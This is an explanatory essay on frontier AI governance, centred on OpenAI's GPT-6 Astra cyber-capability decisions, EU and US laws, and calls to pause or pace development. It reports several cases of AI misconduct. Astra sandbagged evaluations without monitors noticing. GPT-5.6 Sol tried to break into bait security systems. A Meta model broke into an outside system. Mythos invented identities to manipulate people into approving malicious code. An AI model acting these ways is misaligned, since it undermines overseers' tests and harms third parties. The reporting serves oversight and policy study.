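| 2 | 50% |
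| 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the limit keeps AI at the level where failure would have happened anyway, so any reduction in the chance of failure is a gain. This leaves out the benefits people would forgo by not having more powerful AI.

Slower growth can also give safety research time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of such research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Under that assumption, while the risks are small, a year of research offsets a 2.8-fold increase in the harm a failure would do, and a little over two years offsets a ninefold increase. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that slower development has a drawback, because developers reach each level knowing more but also spend more months exposed to its dangers.

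An obvious objection to the climbing argument is that many people who fear an AI catastrophe want to stop AI development rather than make it safer as it continues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for a shutdown of advanced AI development. A halt does not raise the level of power at which AI first fails, so the third premise is false of a halt and the argument doesn't apply to it. Cappelen and colleagues may agree, since they list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their conclusion might support.

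Halting AI development also has difficulties. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* observes that building only 2010-level AI is not a viable safety plan, because many developers would refuse to give up the benefits of stronger systems. A contributor to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fears that people may decide the cause is hopeless if they hear that only a decades-long international ban will be enough.

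A temporary pause is easier to imagine, but its effect depends on what happens during it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, rapid jumps in capability account for half the risk when development runs at full speed, and a pause removes that half immediately. The danger from existing systems continues, but falls as researchers learn more. If they learn nothing, development resumes with the same risks as before. It may even go faster, because companies that keep buying chips during the pause will have more computing power when it ends.

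## Rules that tighten as capability grows

Governments and companies have rarely chosen to halt AI development. Most of the rules they have adopted require more protection as models become more capable. Supporters of this approach think rules are worth having at every stage, because a rule can still govern the next model after a billion people have started using the current one.

### From a threshold to a release decision

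A developer or regulator that works this way goes through six steps with each new model:

1. It defines a capability threshold in advance.
2. It tests the model against the threshold.
3. It attaches requirements to the result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* divides these into security measures, which protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures, which limit what users can get the model to do.
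4. It decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which functions.
5. It watches how people use the model and how the model behaves.
6. It keeps the power to restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer that plans to publish the weights has to get the first four steps right, because it gives up most of the last two by publishing.

Testing also has to start well before a model becomes dangerous. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task models can manage was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs two months to build the required safeguards. Its models could improve for five months between a clean test and the day the safeguards are ready. At that rate, the length of task they can manage would grow by a factor of 2^(5/4.7), or about 2.1. The developer should therefore start building safeguards when a model reaches a little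 under half the dangerous level. If the doubling time fell to three months, it would have to start at under a third.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

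On August 6, 2026, after several days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. Brundage had criticised the company's burden of proof a year earlier, but this time OpenAI acted while it was still unsure. It isolated Astra's test environments, strengthened the encryption of the weights and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

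By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

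The security company Irregular also compared the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, but the increase is large. The last row is a reminder that a model can be Critical without being able to break into everything.

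OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first warning. It limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Refusals alone would still not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer from Astra 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), and from Sol more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

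Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these protections might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI also had to protect against the model acting on its own. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra very hard tasks and left nearby security systems open as bait. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

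OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. A threshold only works if the test measures what a model can really do, so a model that hid its ability could be rated below a threshold it had actually passed. OpenAI saw Astra underperform on purpose mainly when asked to, and Astra had shown enough ability to be rated Critical anyway.

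In the British test of December 1, three months after the release, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave the models only the goal, and they worked out new techniques as they went. This closely resembles the second part of OpenAI's definition.

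The test had several other weaknesses. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

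AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the test ran without OpenAI's safeguards. The result therefore supports OpenAI's decision to require strong safeguards but provides no evidence about how well they work. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. The framework made the company do a good deal of extra work but did not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree that the work was enough.

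### Why each new model reopens the decision

When OpenAI was deciding about Astra, the public already had GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at AISI's hardened network. Astra's release therefore offered people a capability they could not have gained by running more copies of Sol. Suppose attackers using existing models would cause 1,000 incidents a year, and unrestricted access to a new model would add 500. A rule about the new model could prevent up to 500 incidents a year, though it would not reduce the 1,000 caused with existing models.

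Developers have to decide again with every model whether to release it. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses GPT-6.2's abilities in biology, hacking and AI research afresh. A developer that judged one release badly can do better with the next, unless the earlier model was enough by itself to cause the harm.

Google also released its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. On September 30, it gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It also gave the US government early access. The first testers found a flaw that other advanced models had missed in software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. On October 13, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, according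 to Kavukcuoglu (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon*. At first, only paying subscribers could use it in Google's consumer app, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

The restricted period lasted 13 days, which gave Google time to learn from its testers but gave the wider world little time to repair flaws. Anthropic had found in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, so even a flaw that testers reported on the first day might still have been unrepaired when the public got the model.

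A longer delay might not have achieved much more, because OpenAI had already released Astra. Engadget reports that the two models had the same score on a composite of many benchmarks, though this doesn't mean they were equally good at hacking. The first company to reach a new ability can keep it from the public by waiting, but a company that reaches it a month later has much less influence unless its rival has restricted the same ability, as OpenAI partly had.

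### Commitments kept, loosened and missed

OpenAI mostly kept to its framework with Astra and gave up some development time to do so, but it was rewriting the framework during the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports the company's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A revision could make the rules stricter or weaker. Google DeepMind (2025) had added a threshold in a revision, for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

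In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In its revised rules, Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections.

British lawmakers have accused Google DeepMind of failing to meet a commitment from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where leading developers promised to be open about how they test their models. The lawmakers complained that the company had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and had at first offered a minimal document without any real detail about outside testing. In a letter, they called this "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of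 trust* (2025). The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model.

A late report does less direct harm than an unsafe release, but outsiders need the report to judge whether the release was safe. In all three cases, the company decided what its commitment required, and critics could do little except complain.

### Legal powers at each stage

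Governments have begun to turn some of these commitments into law. The table covers the main measures and proposals in the European Union and the United States.

| Measure | When it acts | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Before and after release | Yes |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | During development, at release and after incidents | Yes, but developers set their own thresholds |
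| White House Accord | Mainly during development, through safety teams and auditors | No |
| FRONTIER Act | When a regulator evaluates a model and finds it dangerous | Not yet law |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | During development, and after a model harms someone | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly after release | A bill introduced in July 2026 |

None of the measures now in force requires a developer to get permission before it starts training a model.

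The European Commission holds the strongest power in force. Under the AI Act, it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*). It may also ask for protective measures if its own evaluation raises serious, well-founded concern about a risk to the whole Union. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding, which could address the problem of companies reinterpreting their own promises.

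A developer can be fined for ignoring what the law calls a "request". The limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, a year after the underlying duties took effect. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

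Its capacity to do so is limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who therefore wants the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Soares also notes that Meta has not signed the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply, though it still has to obey the law.

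California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes any important change and the reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does not prevent a company from withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February. It also does not allow California to block a release.

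The federal government used export controls against Fable 5 in June but has otherwise relied mainly on voluntary agreements. Technology executives signed the White House Accord with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard.

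Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people, and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow.

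The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. OpenAI and Anthropic can already do this with the models they host, as the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 showed, so the law would matter most for companies that had not prepared. It would not help with copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

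### Rules before development and rules on use

Most of these measures focus on the finished model. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that this is too late for advanced AI. A faulty brake endangers the public only once the car is on the road, but an AI system may be able to cause harm while its makers are still training or testing it. Checks on the finished system may also be unreliable. Korzekwa gives the example of a researcher who was breeding simulated organisms and wanted to keep them from multiplying faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that multiplied too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop multiplying there, but they kept multiplying outside it.

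Events in 2026 have supported his point about harm before release. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists two other cases. In one, a model that Meta was developing broke into another organisation's system after an outside testing company accidentally left it with internet access. In the other, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos had invented online identities to press people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered the Hugging Face breach or the Meta case.

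Theft is another reason to act early. A company that builds a dangerous model and decides not to release it still has the weights, which someone may steal or leak. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that Meta's LLaMA model spread beyond its intended recipients. CFG wants governments to decide which kinds of system are too risky to build, and to require developers to provide safety guarantees before they begin.

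Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a regulator has to judge it by something else, usually the amount of computing its training will need, as California does. This measure becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that required 10^26 calculations today would require about 10^25 in two years and would fall below the limit in California's law. Lowering the limit to keep up would make the law cover more and more developers, which is the problem Hanson raised with rules aimed at a fixed ability.

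Korzekwa does not offer a complete alternative, and he accepts that rules on finished products may be part of a good system. Checks can also happen between the start of training and public release, such as OpenAI's review before its own staff use a model. A law could require a similar review, with an outside tester present. At that stage, the model can be examined while few people have access to it.

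Rules can also restrict how people use a model. The same model may be harmless when it drafts holiday messages and dangerous when it controls a power station, so a rule against unsupervised control of power stations could prevent the danger while still allowing the messages. Rules on use apply whether the operator runs a hosted or an open-weight model. They work best on hospitals, banks and other organisations that regulators can inspect. They do little to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law, and nothing to stop a model from escaping from a laboratory before it is deployed.

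CFG also cites dangers that appear only after release, but these are as much a reason for rules on use as for rules before development. If a hospital modified a model a year after its release, a regulator that knew only what the model could do on release day would know too little to protect the hospital.

### The call to pace development

By August 2026, the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for pacing development. "Pacing" is a milder word than "pause". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in a comment reported by Axios that it means developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they are forced to, and does not mean a fixed delay.

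In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. In June it called for a global pause, and in August it maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. These positions are compatible if a pause helps when everyone joins but does harm when only the most careful company stops.

For example, suppose a careful company and a less careful one are equally likely to build the most powerful AI first. The chance of disaster is 6% if the careful company is first and 12% if the other is.

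- If both race, the average risk is 9%.
- If the careful company stops alone, its rival always wins and the risk rises to 12%.
- If both slow down and the extra time halves each company's risk, the average falls to 4.5%.

The example depends on the careful company really being more careful. If both companies were equally risky, at 12%, one stopping alone would leave the risk at 12% rather than raise it. Every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and if they all do, nobody will stop first.

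The most obvious objection to pacing is that the term doesn't commit anyone to anything specific. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed some releases and paused some work, but neither is stopping, and both were expected to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks the length of any slowdown will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. A company under pressure has reason to decide that it has taken enough time. CFG gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look too cautious next to competitors' cars.

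Pacing would be more credible if outsiders could check it. The accord's auditors might be able to if the standards due in January require companies to record which tests they ran, the results, and how long they waited before continuing. An agreement between American companies would leave out Chinese developers, some of whom publish their weights. It could still slow the arrival of new abilities, because American companies have usually reached them first.

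### What later rules can still change

A rule that applies before training can affect whether a dangerous ability is ever created. It is too late to do this for hacking at Astra's level, because OpenAI already has that ability, and no government required it to ask before creating it. Such a rule could still affect abilities that no model has yet, such as some of those needed to make biological weapons without expert help.

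Rules applied when a model is released can determine who gets a capability and in what form. Governments and companies can still apply such rules to every hosted model and to every open-weight model whose weights are unpublished. They can no longer do so for GLM-5.3, because its weights are already public. For models like this, they can still set rules for the companies that host or adapt them, and rely on defences outside the model.

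There is little time to make some of these choices, because Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Until then, OpenAI's restrictions can keep most people from using that ability freely, which gives organisations time to fix their networks. He advises them to install security updates within hours, take unnecessary systems off the internet and replace systems they cannot update or monitor.

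Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to Transformer. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, probably after anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Astra. On AISI's February trend, the length of hacking task that the best models can manage would have grown about 14-fold over those 18 months. The law would come too late to control who could use Astra's abilities, but it would apply to the much more capable models that developers would be building by then.
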